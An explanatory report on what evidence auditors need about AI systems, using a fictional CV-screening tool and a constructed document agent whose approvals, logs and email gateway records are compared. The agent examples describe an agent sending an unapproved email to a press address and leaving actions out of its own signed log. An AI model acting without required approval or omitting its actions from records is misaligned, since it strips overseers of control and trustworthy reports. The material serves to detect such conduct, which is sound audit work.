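# Evidence that auditors require about AI systems: ownership, data, testing, monitoring and incident response

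## What an audit of an AI system is

An audit of an AI system is a systematic check of the system, or of a claim about it, against stated criteria. The auditor gathers evidence, compares it with the criteria and reports a conclusion to people who will rely on it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2026) defines an audit of any kind as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and judging how far the criteria are met. The organisation being audited is the auditee. Assurance is the justified confidence that readers gain from the conclusion.

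In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) argues that audits produce information, which regulators, citizens' groups and others must then work to understand and apply. Audits do not themselves repair systems or punish anyone. For example, American Airlines developed SABRE, a reservation system for travel agents, in 1960, and competing airlines later noticed that their flights were repeatedly missing from its search results. They compiled data on the pattern, and Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026) counts this work among the earliest AI audits. The competitors could document the bias but had no power to end it. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had that power, opened an investigation in 1983 and eventually banned such "display bias".

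### A CV-screening tool

A fictional employer buys a CV-screening tool from a vendor. The vendor is the provider, the organisation that builds or supplies the AI system, and the employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Each month the tool scores 10,000 applications and recommends 3,000 for interview. It recommends 2,000 of the 6,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 of the 4,000 from group B. Later the vendor updates the tool, and the share of applications it recommends rises from 30% to 40%.

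### The five parts of an audit

An audit has a claim or subject, criteria, evidence, a conclusion, and people who rely on the conclusion. This structure comes from accountancy, where ISAE 3000 is the international standard for assurance on anything other than historical financial information. In the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' national edition, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2015), a practitioner uses evidence to judge a subject against criteria, and gives a conclusion meant to raise the confidence of people other than the party responsible for the subject. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) applies this model to AI as the "criterion audit" and derives criteria for auditing hiring algorithms.

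An auditor may check a claim that somebody else has made, such as a vendor's accuracy figure, or measure the tool directly if nobody has measured it yet. ISAE 3000 allows both. Vague claims cause problems before the work begins. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives "our agent is safe" as an example of a claim that nobody can check. It requires a checkable claim to specify the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim holds.

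In a teaching example constructed by Zhao, a firm states that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The checkable version of this claim covers only emails with attachments sent in March under version 3 of one policy, and a person may approve a batch in advance. Supporting that narrower claim requires evidence about every such email in the period, while one email without a valid approval would contradict it.

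Criteria are the rules, standards or policies against which the auditor judges. If the employer says only that its tool is fair, the auditor has no criteria to apply. The employer would have to say which measure of fairness it means and what value counts as a failure. Some criteria come from law, and an organisation can write others for particular readers. According to the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), suitable criteria are relevant, neutral, understandable and reliable, and leave out nothing important. An employer that picked its measure of fairness after seeing the results would struggle to defend it as neutral.

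Audit evidence is the material that supports the auditor's conclusion: records, test results, observations and interviews. How much a record proves depends partly on who wrote it and who could have altered it. The auditor compares the evidence with each criterion to reach findings, then weighs the findings together to reach a conclusion. Sometimes the evidence is too incomplete to settle a claim. If the tool's scores for June no longer exist, for example, a claim about June may be neither supported nor contradicted, and Zhao would have the auditor report it as undecidable and name the missing record. Under ISAE 3000, if the auditor cannot obtain the assurance sought and a qualified conclusion would not be enough, the auditor must decline to give a conclusion or withdraw.

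The people who rely on the conclusion must include someone other than the party responsible for the system, but they need not be outsiders. ICAEW accepts, for example, a board that wants assurance about operations its own managers run. For the CV-screening tool, the people relying on the conclusion might be the employer's directors, a regulator or rejected applicants, and a report written for one of these may be of little use to another. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), in its *Glossary of Terms* (2024), calls the kind of information they receive "accountability inputs". Consequences usually come from regulators, courts and the market.

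### Evaluation, certification, impact assessment and monitoring

People often say "audit" when they mean a model evaluation, which measures some property of a model or system, such as how often the CV-screening tool agrees with experienced recruiters. According to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026), a test yields observations about behaviour under particular conditions, while an audit must judge whether the evidence is adequate for the claim and state the limits of that judgement. One of the paper's examples is an image classifier that must stay accurate when a tester adds a set level of noise to the pictures. Passing that test doesn't show how well the classifier handles fog or poor lighting.

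In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed 58 documents on AI audits that look beyond the model to the system around it, and concluded that these audits are closer to evaluations than to formal audits. Over half of the documents specified no auditor role, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. About two thirds propose an approach without applying an existing one, so the counts describe the research literature better than commercial practice.

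In certification, a body issues a certificate attesting that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements, and it often uses an audit to find out whether this is so. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) list the certification audit as one type of third-party audit. NTIA likewise treats "audit" as a broader term than demonstrating that something meets specified requirements, since an audit can also examine how trustworthy a system is regardless of what anyone has claimed. A certificate applies only to what is in its scope, so one that covers the vendor's procedure for approving software does not establish that the tool picks suitable people.

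In an impact assessment, an organisation sets out in advance whom a system could affect, how badly, and what it intends to do about that. Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, as IBM's *What is an AI audit?* summarises it, requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publicly report the results for high-impact systems. The department assesses its own system, and an auditor could later check whether its answers were true. Legislation does not always distinguish impact assessments from audits. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that a legal provision on audits may refer to a self-assessment of this kind or to a rigorous review by independent entities with access to the data. Readers therefore have to check what such a law requires as an "audit".

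Monitoring is the routine work of counting recommendations, tracking errors and raising alerts while the system runs. An audit draws on the records this produces. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026) describes the audit as the layer that uses operational evidence to validate claims about governance. For example, if monitoring charts the share of applicants recommended each month, an auditor checks that the chart counted every application and that someone responded when the share changed.

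### Who carries out the audit

ISO sorts audits by the auditor's relationship to the auditee. In an internal or first-party audit, an organisation examines itself or has someone do so on its behalf. In a second-party audit, a customer or another party with an interest in the organisation examines it. Independent auditing organisations and public authorities carry out third-party audits. The employer's internal audit department could examine how recruiters use the CV-screening tool's scores. As the vendor's customer, the employer could also audit the vendor, and an independent firm or a regulator could audit either company. Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist interviewed by Penn Engineering, wants buyers to feel able to ask for an audit before they sign a contract for an AI service. A vendor probably has most reason to agree at that stage.

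Sources define audit terms differently. NTIA uses "second party" for a contractor, while ISO uses it for customers, and NTIA reserves the word "audit" for independent evaluations. Diakopoulos would call a product team's review of its own work an evaluation or an assurance exercise, and thinks the worth of any internal audit depends on the power and independence of the unit that does it. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, add that organisations rarely share the results of internal audits with outsiders, who do not regard such audits as credible. A vendor's announcement that its product has passed an audit therefore means little until the reader knows who did the audit and what criteria they used. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), a field scan that catalogued 438 individuals and 189 organisations in or near AI auditing, warned that such claims are difficult to verify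 because the field lacks clear definitions and widely used standards.

Metaxa uses "AI audit" even more narrowly, to mean systematic probing from the outside, typically without the auditee's cooperation. The airlines that examined SABRE worked this way. Outside probing can uncover a pattern in what a system does, which is often what the public most wants to know, but the auditor needs the auditee's records to find out who inside the company approved the system and what they did when it failed.

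### Why AI strains ordinary IT audit

IT auditors spend much of their time on controls, the procedures and technical measures meant to prevent, detect or correct failures. BDO's *Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from an accounting firm, lists the traditional areas as user access, program change, computer operations and program development. In a payroll system, for example, the auditor checks that only authorised staff could alter the software and that someone approved each change. These controls still matter for AI, but the auditor of software with written rules can also read those rules. The UK's National Audit Office points out that a machine learning model develops its rules from data. It adds that outsiders cannot always tell what the model will learn, and that the resulting rules are often difficult to understand or interrogate.

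The outputs are also statistical. One wrong salary means a payroll program has a fault, but a screening tool that recommends one unsuitable applicant may be working as well as its vendor promised, so the auditor can judge it only by its error rate over many applicants. Some systems also give different answers to the same input, which makes a single successful demonstration weak evidence about them. A writer in Internal Auditor, the magazine of the Institute of Internal Auditors, notes that the performance of AI models can improve or worsen over time because they are probabilistic.

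An AI system's behaviour depends on data as well as code. BDO treats two risks separately from the general IT controls. Poor or unrepresentative data can bias a model, and changes in data patterns or business conditions can cause drift, which is a change over time in a system's inputs, outputs or accuracy. The CV-screening tool may become less accurate if a different kind of applicant starts applying, even though the software hasn't changed. Owotogbe and colleagues similarly point out that evidence gathered before deployment can become outdated once the data, the model or the conditions of use change. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes third-party audits for the developers of the most capable models, also recommends ongoing assessment because a check at a single point in time can quickly become outdated or incomplete.

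Suppliers make AI systems harder to audit. Many deployers buy a tool that runs on another company's model, and an update anywhere in that chain can change results without appearing in the deployer's change log. Deployers can also lose access to a model. Davis and colleagues describe how Belo, a financial technology firm in Argentina, lost access to Anthropic's model Claude without warning, which disrupted service for more than 60 accounts. Only a quarter of the audits in their review discussed explicit involvement of vendors. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if the underlying frontier model or system has also been audited. Few deployers could meet that standard today, so auditors will usually have to state which facts about the supplier they are taking on trust.

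IT audit tends to assume that a person reviews each step. AI agents remove this safeguard because they carry out a task by taking a series of actions themselves. Kale (2026), in *Addressing Control Gaps in Agentic AI Governance*, describes the controls that organisations with agents are likely to have, such as human approval before a high-impact action and a log of the agent's activities. Actions that do not need approval go ahead unreviewed, and the auditor has to reconstruct them afterwards. Zhao notes that the agent's own log may be the only record of an action, and that the agent often records its own approvals.

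Verma and colleagues define auditability as a system's ability to be independently evaluated against set standards, whether or not the model is explainable. They tie it to documentation, traceable data and access to logs. On that view, much of the evidence an auditor needs comes from the organisation that builds or runs the model.

### The five matters an auditor must establish

For a system such as the CV-screening tool, the auditor's questions fall under five headings.

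| Matter | Question | For the CV-screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Who has the duty and the authority to approve, change and stop the system? | Who at the employer can switch the tool off after a vendor update? |
| Data | Where did the data come from, what happened to them on the way, and do they suit this use? | Do the CVs behind the tool resemble those of the people now applying? |
| Testing | How accurate is the system, and does it treat groups differently? | Does it recommend suitable people, and what explains its results for groups A and B? |
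| Monitoring | Would someone notice a change in performance, and at what value must they act? | Did the rise from 30% to 40% prompt a review? |
| Incident response | When the system fails, who limits the harm, finds the cause and corrects it? | What happens to applicants whom a faulty version rejected? |

Auditors often discover a weakness under one heading while examining another. The National Audit Office, which worked on machine learning audits with its counterparts in Norway, the Netherlands, Finland and Germany, reports that a model's developers are almost never its owners within the decision-making process, and that the owners may not communicate their requirements. Developers tend to optimise particular numeric measures and can neglect compliance and fairness. Suppose the employer never told the vendor which mistakes matter most in its hiring. The vendor's test report could then be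 accurate but of little use to the employer. Better testing alone would not fix this, because nobody at the employer had taken responsibility for deciding what the tool was for.

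## What makes a record good evidence

A vendor's test report can be accurate and still be poor evidence for the employer that bought the tool. Financial auditors judge evidence by the rules in the international standard ISA 500, and ISAE 3000 uses the same basic terms. Auditors of AI systems can borrow most of these rules, but the system under audit may have written the only record of what it did, a problem that is rarer in accounting.

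### Sufficiency, relevance and reliability

IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500 Audit Evidence* (2023) defines sufficiency as the quantity of audit evidence and appropriateness as its quality. Quality depends on relevance and reliability. Relevance is the logical connection between the evidence and the point the auditor is testing. Reliability is how far the auditor can trust the evidence, given its source, its nature and the circumstances in which the auditor obtained it.

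An auditor needs more evidence when the risk of error is high and less when the evidence is good. But more evidence may not make up for poor quality. Suppose the employer hands over twelve monthly letters in which the vendor states that the CV-screening tool worked properly. Twelve letters prove little more than one, because they all come from the same interested party and the auditor has not checked the basis for any of them.

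Relevance can depend on where the auditor starts. If an auditor suspects that a company has overstated its debts, the auditor can sensibly start from the recorded debts and look for an invoice behind each one. If the auditor suspects that the company left debts out, the list of recorded debts is no help, and the auditor has to start from something else, such as unpaid invoices or payments made after the end of the year.

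The same reasoning applies to the tool's log, which shows 10,000 scored applications each month. To check whether those entries are genuine, the auditor picks some from the log and looks for the matching applications. A log can contain only genuine entries and still lack what auditors call completeness, which means that it contains every relevant event. The auditor therefore also checks whether the tool scored everyone who applied, by starting from the careers website's record of applications received and looking for each one in the log.

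ISA 500 also states that evidence is usually more reliable if it comes from an independent source outside the auditee, or if the auditor obtained it directly. Written records are usually better than spoken accounts, and originals better than copies. An auditee's internal records are more reliable when it has effective controls over how staff prepare and keep them. The standard warns that all of these generalisations have important exceptions. For example, a consultant with no ties to the vendor is independent, but is a poor source if they have never seen the version of the tool now in use.

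Evidence that contradicts the auditee's claims counts as much as evidence that supports them. Missing information sometimes counts too. For example, IAASA's text treats it as evidence if managers refuse to confirm in writing something they said in a meeting. The text also notes that some electronic information may become impossible to retrieve after a time, so an auditor may have to ask the auditee early on to keep it. This matters for AI systems because a vendor may delete old scores or replace the model that produced them.

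The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes these standards, opened a consultation in August 2026 on new versions of ISA 500 and two related standards (IAASB, 2026). *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), from Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, summarises the changes. Auditors must currently "consider" the relevance and reliability of information, and the proposal would require them to evaluate both. The draft names five attributes of reliable information: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. Auditors would judge which of these matter in a given case. The draft also makes explicit that information becomes audit evidence only after an auditor has applied audit procedures to it, so a log file that the vendor emails to the auditor would not count until then. The IAASB aims to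 finish the final text in the last quarter of 2027 (*Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027*, 2026). The new rules would cover accounting periods that begin about 18 months after approval.

### How auditors obtain evidence

Inquiry, which means asking people, is the weakest of the main procedures. Under ISA 500, inquiry alone does not ordinarily provide enough evidence that a control worked. It can still uncover problems. For example, a recruiter might admit to ignoring the tool's scores, which probably isn't recorded in any document.

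Re-performance provides the strongest evidence, because the auditor repeats a test or control independently instead of relying on the auditee's result. An auditor could run a sample of June's CVs through the tool and compare the new scores with those in the log. This can be difficult with AI systems because the vendor must have kept the June version. If the tool can give different scores to the same CV, the auditor must also decide beforehand how large a difference is acceptable. Re-performance does not show what recruiters did with the scores in June.

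Document inspection and observation fall between these two, and which is stronger depends on the question. Watching a recruiter review the tool's recommendations gives the auditor direct evidence, but only about that moment, and people may work more carefully while being watched. Documents can cover a whole year, but their reliability depends on who produced them and under what controls. Auditors therefore combine procedures. Consistent evidence from different sources gives more assurance than the same items considered separately.

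The right audit procedure also depends on whether the auditor is assessing a control's design or its operation. Suppose the employer has a rule that a manager must approve every update from the vendor before recruiters use the new version. The design is effective if the rule would work when people follow it. An auditor can often judge this by reading the procedure and asking whether the manager sees test results before approving and whether the vendor can install an update without telling anyone. If the vendor can do this, the design has failed and there is little point in testing further.

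Operating effectiveness is whether people followed the rule over the period. Under IAASA's text, auditors decide in advance what would indicate that a control worked and what would count as a deviation. Here, a deviation might be an approval dated after the new version went live. The auditor would get a list of the year's updates, preferably from the vendor, and look for a dated approval for each. An auditor who started from the employer's file of approvals could find every approval in order and would still miss any update that nobody approved.

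### Auditable claims and their verdicts

An auditor can judge a record's relevance only against a definite claim. Zhao calls a claim "auditable" if it has a stated policy, scope, records and decision rule, and if the auditor can obtain the records from their named writers. The parties settle all of this before the auditor reaches a verdict. Otherwise, an auditee could wait for an exception to turn up and then argue that the claim never covered it.

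This adapts a step from ordinary assurance work. Before accepting an engagement under ISAE 3000, a practitioner checks whether the criteria are suitable and whether the necessary evidence is available.

An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that an authenticated action within its scope broke the policy. It is supported if the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope and that each one complied. In all other cases it is undecidable. If the violation is an absence, such as a missing approval, the record that should contain the approval must also be complete for the relevant period. Otherwise, the auditor cannot tell whether the approval was never given or was lost.

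Zhao does not present these verdicts as assurance opinions and does not address sampling, the auditor's independence or materiality (whether an error is large enough to matter to the reader). A professional auditor who found one unapproved email among 50,000 would have to consider all three.

### The document agent, state by state

The claim that a person approved the agent's external emails in March shows how the verdicts work. Zhao constructed the records for this example, and no agent ran. In the example, the agent reads, summarises and emails the documents in one legal matter. The firm's policy requires a signed-in person to approve a permission naming the recipient and the attachment before the agent sends the email.

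Three records are relevant to it, each produced by a different system. The agent keeps a log of its own actions. An authorization server issues permissions and logs each one. Every external email must pass through the mail gateway, which logs deliveries and computes each attachment's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The case then goes through five states of the evidence.

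In state A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which lists the tools the agent may use and includes an approval step. It shows that the agent could email any outside address, even though its task involves only one outside lawyer. It contains no record of any email, so the auditor cannot tell whether the claim about March is true. A policy document or system diagram would not settle the claim either.

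State B adds records of an email sent on 4 March. The agent's log lists a permission. The authorization server logged at 10:02:11 that a user approved that permission for the same recipient and attachment, and the gateway logged the delivery four seconds later with a matching hash. The three records were written separately and match, so this email met the policy. The whole claim remains unsupported until the auditor has matched every other delivery in March.

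In state C, an email with an attachment went to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation, given in its chat window under a user's account, but lists no permission. The server's log is complete for the period in which the server could have issued one, and contains none. The email broke the policy because the policy requires a permission from the server, and the agent's own interface wrote the chat confirmation. This email alone contradicts the claim about March. The violation does not establish that the user never meant to send the email.

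In State D, the agent's log entry for an email names no permission and lacks the identifier that would link the entry to the other logs. The firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. Perhaps nobody approved the email, or perhaps the record of the approval was lost with the log, so reporting a breach of the policy would be a mistake. The auditor reports the email as undecidable and the lost log separately, as a failure of record-keeping.

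In State E, the agent log has a valid signature and lists three emails with attachments, but the gateway recorded four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that it does not log, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account. No permission matches the fourth email, but the auditor cannot determine whether the agent sent it without another record, such as one from the gateway that identifies the program that connected to it.

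Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to understand the systems' limitations and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. A record that somebody clicked "approve" is not evidence of either, and even a good approval email or a detailed log cannot show what the approver understood.

### Why refuting a claim is easier than supporting it

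State C settled the claim with one email, partly because a single exception disproves any statement about "every" email. Zhao also proves a result about who must have written the evidence. The proof assumes that the auditee may omit actions from its own records but never invents any, and that independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them.

Suppose the agent's log for March lists two emails, *a* and *b*, both sent with valid permissions. The log would look the same whether the agent sent only those two or also sent a third, *c*, without permission and left it out of the log. An auditor who reads only that log must therefore give the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent *c*, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

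An independent record can settle whether the claim is true. If the gateway recorded *c* as the agent's email and the server's complete log contains no permission for it, the two records contradict the claim. Evidence supports the claim only if it would have exposed a violation had one occurred, and the auditee's own records cannot provide such evidence.

An auditor should ask whom a record is independent of. In the email case, the "independent" writers are the authorization server and the mail gateway, which are run by other teams at the same firm. That is adequate if the auditor is worried about a faulty agent or a careless project team. It is much weaker if the auditor suspects that management wants to hide something, because management could instruct those teams too.

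The result also applies to claims about every action, but many claims about AI systems are about rates. If a vendor claims that its tool misjudges fewer than 5% of applicants, one bad recommendation doesn't refute the claim. The log's completeness still matters, because omitting the worst mistakes would make the reported rate too low.

### Why a signed log can be incomplete

Vendors often offer tamper-evident logs as audit trails. "Tamper-evident" means that a later change leaves a detectable trace. Such a log usually has a hash chain, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it, so an edit to an old entry no longer matches what follows. A digital signature then shows who supplied the entries. The following steps show how a log of this kind can pass every check and still omit something:

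1. The agent sends emails *a* and *b* and writes an entry for each.
2. It sends email *c* and writes nothing.
3. The software chains the two entries together and signs them.
4. An auditor recomputes the fingerprints and checks the signature. Everything matches, because nobody has altered the entries for *a* and *b*.
5. The auditor finds no gap where *c* should be, since *c* was never part of the chain.

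The log has integrity, in that its entries are what the agent originally wrote, but it isn't complete. If nobody outside the auditee holds a copy of an earlier fingerprint, the auditee can also defeat the integrity check by rewriting the log, recomputing the whole chain and signing it again. Giving an outside party a fingerprint at regular intervals exposes such rewriting, but doesn't address *c*.

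*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications. The hash chain that an agent's software kept over its own log revealed none of them, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28.

To test whether the log is complete, the auditor compares it with a record that the agent does not write. The auditor traces entries from the outside record to the log to find omissions, and from the log to the outside record to find entries for things that did not happen. For the CV-screening tool, the careers website could serve as the outside record of applications, and the employer's calendar system as the record of interviews. Neither would reveal an application that bypassed both the website and the tool, such as a CV emailed directly to a manager. Zhao accepts this limit because no audit of logs can rule out an action that avoided every recorded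 path.

### Evidence grades and declared scope

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades the integrity of evidence from 0 to 3 according to who could have altered it without detection. This is one of three grades used to rate how independent an audit is. The other two cover who controls the auditor and which technical components the auditor shares with the auditee.

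| Grade | Typical record | What could still go undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI system's own account of what it did | Changes by the system itself or by anyone who runs it |
| 1 | Logs that the provider controls | Changes by the operator, the host or the provider |
| 2 | Signed logs whose fingerprints an outside party has witnessed | Records that the provider invented before signing them |
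| 3 | Records from protected hardware that proves which code was running | Tampering by someone who has compromised the hardware |

The evidence for a conclusion takes the grade of the weakest record the conclusion depends on. If the employer's auditor relies on a grade 2 log of scores and a grade 1 spreadsheet of approvals, the evidence is grade 1. This rule is sensible because anyone who wanted to deceive the auditor would alter the spreadsheet.

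Grade 3 records are not always worth the extra effort. Ghanem and Al-Bander modelled four kinds of fault in an agent that checks invoices, and for all four a grade 2 record was as useful as a grade 3 one. Grade 3 was more useful only when they added a provider that fabricates records before committing to them. They chose the model's inputs instead of measuring them, so the model illustrates the logic of the grades but doesn't predict how many faults an audit would find. Even at grade 3, the hardware proves only which code ran, not that the code behaved properly.

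A high grade also doesn't show how much of its subject a record covers. If a program reads a web page up to a size limit and computes a fingerprint of what it read, the fingerprint is correct and the record could qualify for grade 3, but it is evidence about only the first part of the page. This happens in practice. A company that verifies records had observed the 3,413 public addresses in its register 4,734 times. It had to exclude 82 of the addresses because its readings might have been partial, and 74 of those had returned exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most its instrument would read.

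Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore add a declared-scope rule. Every record that a conclusion depends on must state whether the observation finished, what population the record came from, and what its maker excluded and why. Without this statement, a record of any grade can support conclusions only about the part observed.

The CV-screening tool could easily have the same problem. If the vendor's export stopped at 8,000 rows, the auditor would receive genuine scores for only 8,000 of the month's 10,000 applicants. If the export also sorted applicants by score, the missing 2,000 might all be people the tool rejected, and any figure the auditor calculated from the file would be badly wrong. A declared scope would catch this kind of accident, but a vendor could still make a false declaration, so for claims that matter the auditor also needs a count from another source, such as the careers website.

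### What EU law and the logging standards require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. Tools that filter job applications count as high-risk, and the duty applies to them from December 2027. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an expert article from the German technical association, the logs should help identify risks and significant modifications, let the provider monitor the system after it goes into use, and let the deployer oversee its operation.

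The Act specifies minimum log contents for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance (for example, by their faces), but not for other systems, such as CV-screening tools. The biometric logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

Article 12 leaves much to the provider. Zhao points out that it does not name the records that would settle a given claim, or who should write them. Ghanem and Al-Bander add that it requires automatic logging but not tamper-evidence, and argue that logs need at least grade 2 to have value as proof. On this reading, a provider could comply with a log that it can rewrite unnoticed. An auditor should treat compliance as a sign that logs exist, and then test them like any other internal record.

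Two standards are meant to fill in some of the detail. The draft European standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging and is intended for harmonisation under the Act, after which providers who follow it could presume that they meet the matching legal requirements. It refers to the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 for help with design. A draft of that international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), was open for voting from November 2025 to February 2026. Zhao reports that ISO/IEC 24970 reached the final-draft stage in August 2026 and that prEN 18229-1 was still awaiting approval at the end of September. An auditor who uses a draft standard as a criterion has to state which version, because the text may change.

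According to VDE, three situations trigger logging under the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970: routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. Log entries include time stamps, component identifiers, details of errors and how the system handled them, and, where privacy permits, user identities. The draft prescribes no fixed format, so two vendors could both follow it and produce logs that an auditor cannot easily compare.

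Whether a log is useful at all can depend on which fields it records. Zhao examined another draft, from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, that lists seven minimum fields for the audit records of AI agents. The fields include the action the agent requested but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. A log with only those fields could contain an entry for every email the agent sent and still be useless for checking whether a person had approved the recipients.

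### Privacy and cost

One objection is that all this logging would be expensive and intrusive. A complete record of the CV-screening tool's work would contain the employment histories of 10,000 people a month, most of whom the employer will never hire. Giving an outside party a copy would double the number of places where someone could steal it. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge the tension, since higher evidence grades mean that organisations keep more records for longer.

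The objection is a strong argument against logging everything, but an auditable claim doesn't require that much logging. The parties decide in advance which records would settle the claim, so they can also decide what to leave out. Zhao recommends limiting the independent record to the fields that the decision rule needs, and restricting who can access it and how long it is kept. Similarly, Ghanem and Al-Bander would make only the records that a conclusion depends on tamper-evident. According to VDE, the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 also reserves long-term storage for logs that legal or regulatory purposes require, and allows third parties access only if they can keep the logs secure and delete them afterwards.

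File fingerprints, or hashes, also help. In the email case, the gateway stored a hash of each attachment, so the auditor could establish, without reading the document, that the agent had sent the one the user approved. Hashes show whether two files are the same but not what they contain, so they couldn't show whether an attachment revealed a client's identity or whether the CV-screening tool had rejected a well-qualified applicant.

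Dai and colleagues measured the storage that their outside log needed in one set of runs. The log needed at least 1.08 times the size of the records it checked, but it actually took up 2.78 times their size, mainly because some of the software rewrote its whole file at every step and the researchers kept every copy. Tripling or quadrupling total storage adds a noticeable cost, but rarely a prohibitive one for text. Staff time is likely to be the larger expense, since somebody has to compare the two records and investigate the mismatches.

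Even a well-designed narrower log covers only the questions that people thought of when they set it up. If a rejected applicant sues two years later over something that nobody had considered, the employer may have deleted the relevant records under a reasonable retention policy. The auditor's verdict would then be "undecidable", which the applicant would probably find hard to accept.

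## The main audit frameworks and what they ask for

Several public bodies and professional associations have published frameworks that help auditors decide which records to request, often with questions to ask. Most are voluntary, but a contract, a regulator or the auditee's own policy can make one the criteria for an audit. The EU AI Act, however, is law, and it will require a vendor that sells a CV-screening tool in the EU to produce certain documents even if no one plans an audit.

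### Frameworks from public audit offices

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2021), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists 31 practices in *An Accountability Framework for Federal Agencies and Other Entities*, grouped under governance, data, performance and monitoring. The framework creates no legal duties, but agencies can use it to see how an auditor is likely to examine their AI systems.

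For most practices, GAO has the auditor collect particular documents, review them and interview the people involved. In some procedures, the auditor also runs a statistical analysis on samples of the training data to check the agency's own assessment of the data's reliability. In others, the auditor collects the model and its code and runs test cases to see how accurate the results are and whether they are reproducible. These checks require access that a vendor may refuse, so GAO advises agencies to write access to data, models and parameters into their contracts. If an employer bought its CV-screening tool without such a clause, its auditor may have little beyond documents and interviews.

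GAO also wants auditors to ask whether the system does its job better than conventional methods. A CV-screening tool could meet every target in its contract and still choose worse candidates than recruiters did without it, and auditors would not discover this by testing the tool alone.

Under GAO's framework, the agency must choose its own performance metrics and decide how much drift it will accept. GAO developed the practices from a forum of experts, a literature review and interviews, and had officials and specialists validate them. This process is good evidence that specialists consider the practices sensible, but not that systems audited this way fail less often.

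The audit offices of the UK, Brazil, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway have jointly produced an audit catalogue. According to the National Audit Office (NAO), it covers governance and accountability, data, model development, evaluation before deployment, change control, and live operation. The change control area is relevant to cases like the vendor's update to the CV-screening tool. A helper tool sets out the controls that auditors should expect. The catalogue is not binding, but Daniel Lambauer told public bodies in *How to audit artificial intelligence models*, an NAO article on the first edition, that it gave them "fair warning" of what auditors would look for.

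Beckstrom and Lambauer, who both worked on the first edition, differ on how much technical skill an auditor needs. Beckstrom, in *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, argues that highly specialised knowledge is not always necessary if the agency has ample documentation and staff who understand the model. His questions include whether anyone can maintain the model once the outside consultants leave. Lambauer expects auditors to understand common coding languages, model implementations and cloud services. The two positions fit different kinds of work, because an auditor can ask about maintenance without reading code but must be able to read it to re-perform a test.

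Norway's audit office, Riksrevisjonen, has used the earlier edition, together with a Dutch framework, to examine four government AI systems. Its *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI* turns the two documents into a list of questions, each graded low, medium or high. The office counts these grades as 0, 0.5 and 1 and calculates a percentage for each ethical principle, such as equal treatment. It calls the result an "activity level", because a low or medium grade may be good enough for some systems.

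A system can score well on percentages like these despite a serious failure. Six of the questions concern equal treatment, and one of them is whether the data and model cause discrimination. If all six carry equal weight, a system with a low grade on that question and high grades on the rest scores 83%. Readers of the Norwegian results, or of any similar score, therefore need the individual grades as well as the total.

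### Guidance from internal auditors and accountants

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) is the professional body for people who audit their own organisations. Its *Artificial intelligence in internal auditing* describes the IIA's framework as practical guidance on governing, managing and auditing AI, which auditors can use to assess an organisation's AI strategy, governance maturity and AI risks. The IIA added support tools in 2026. Because the framework is guidance, an internal auditor can adapt it. It is better suited to reviewing how the employer manages AI overall than to testing whether one tool treats applicants fairly.

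COSO, a committee sponsored by five US accounting and audit associations, publishes an internal control framework that many companies use for financial reporting. Its February 2026 guidance, *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (Emett et al., 2026), applies the framework's 17 principles to eight types of task, such as extracting data, making forecasts and carrying out multi-step work. It recommends treating an AI system's outputs as claims that need validation and giving each tool a named owner with the authority to change it.

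The guidance is particularly useful on settings that ordinary change logs can miss. Emett and colleagues treat prompts, thresholds and connections to data sources as critical parts of a system's configuration that need the same rigour as other system settings. For example, if the CV-screening tool runs on a language model, someone at the vendor could add an instruction to prefer candidates without employment gaps. The tool's recommendations could then change considerably without any change to the software, and an auditor would need the history of the instructions to find out why.

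Shadow AI Watch, a website that summarises the guidance, reports that COSO also recommends a log of each problem, its root cause, the correction and the follow-up test. For forecasts and judgements, COSO recommends comparing what the system predicted with what later happened. An employer could do this only for the applicants it hired, because it never saw the rejected ones work.

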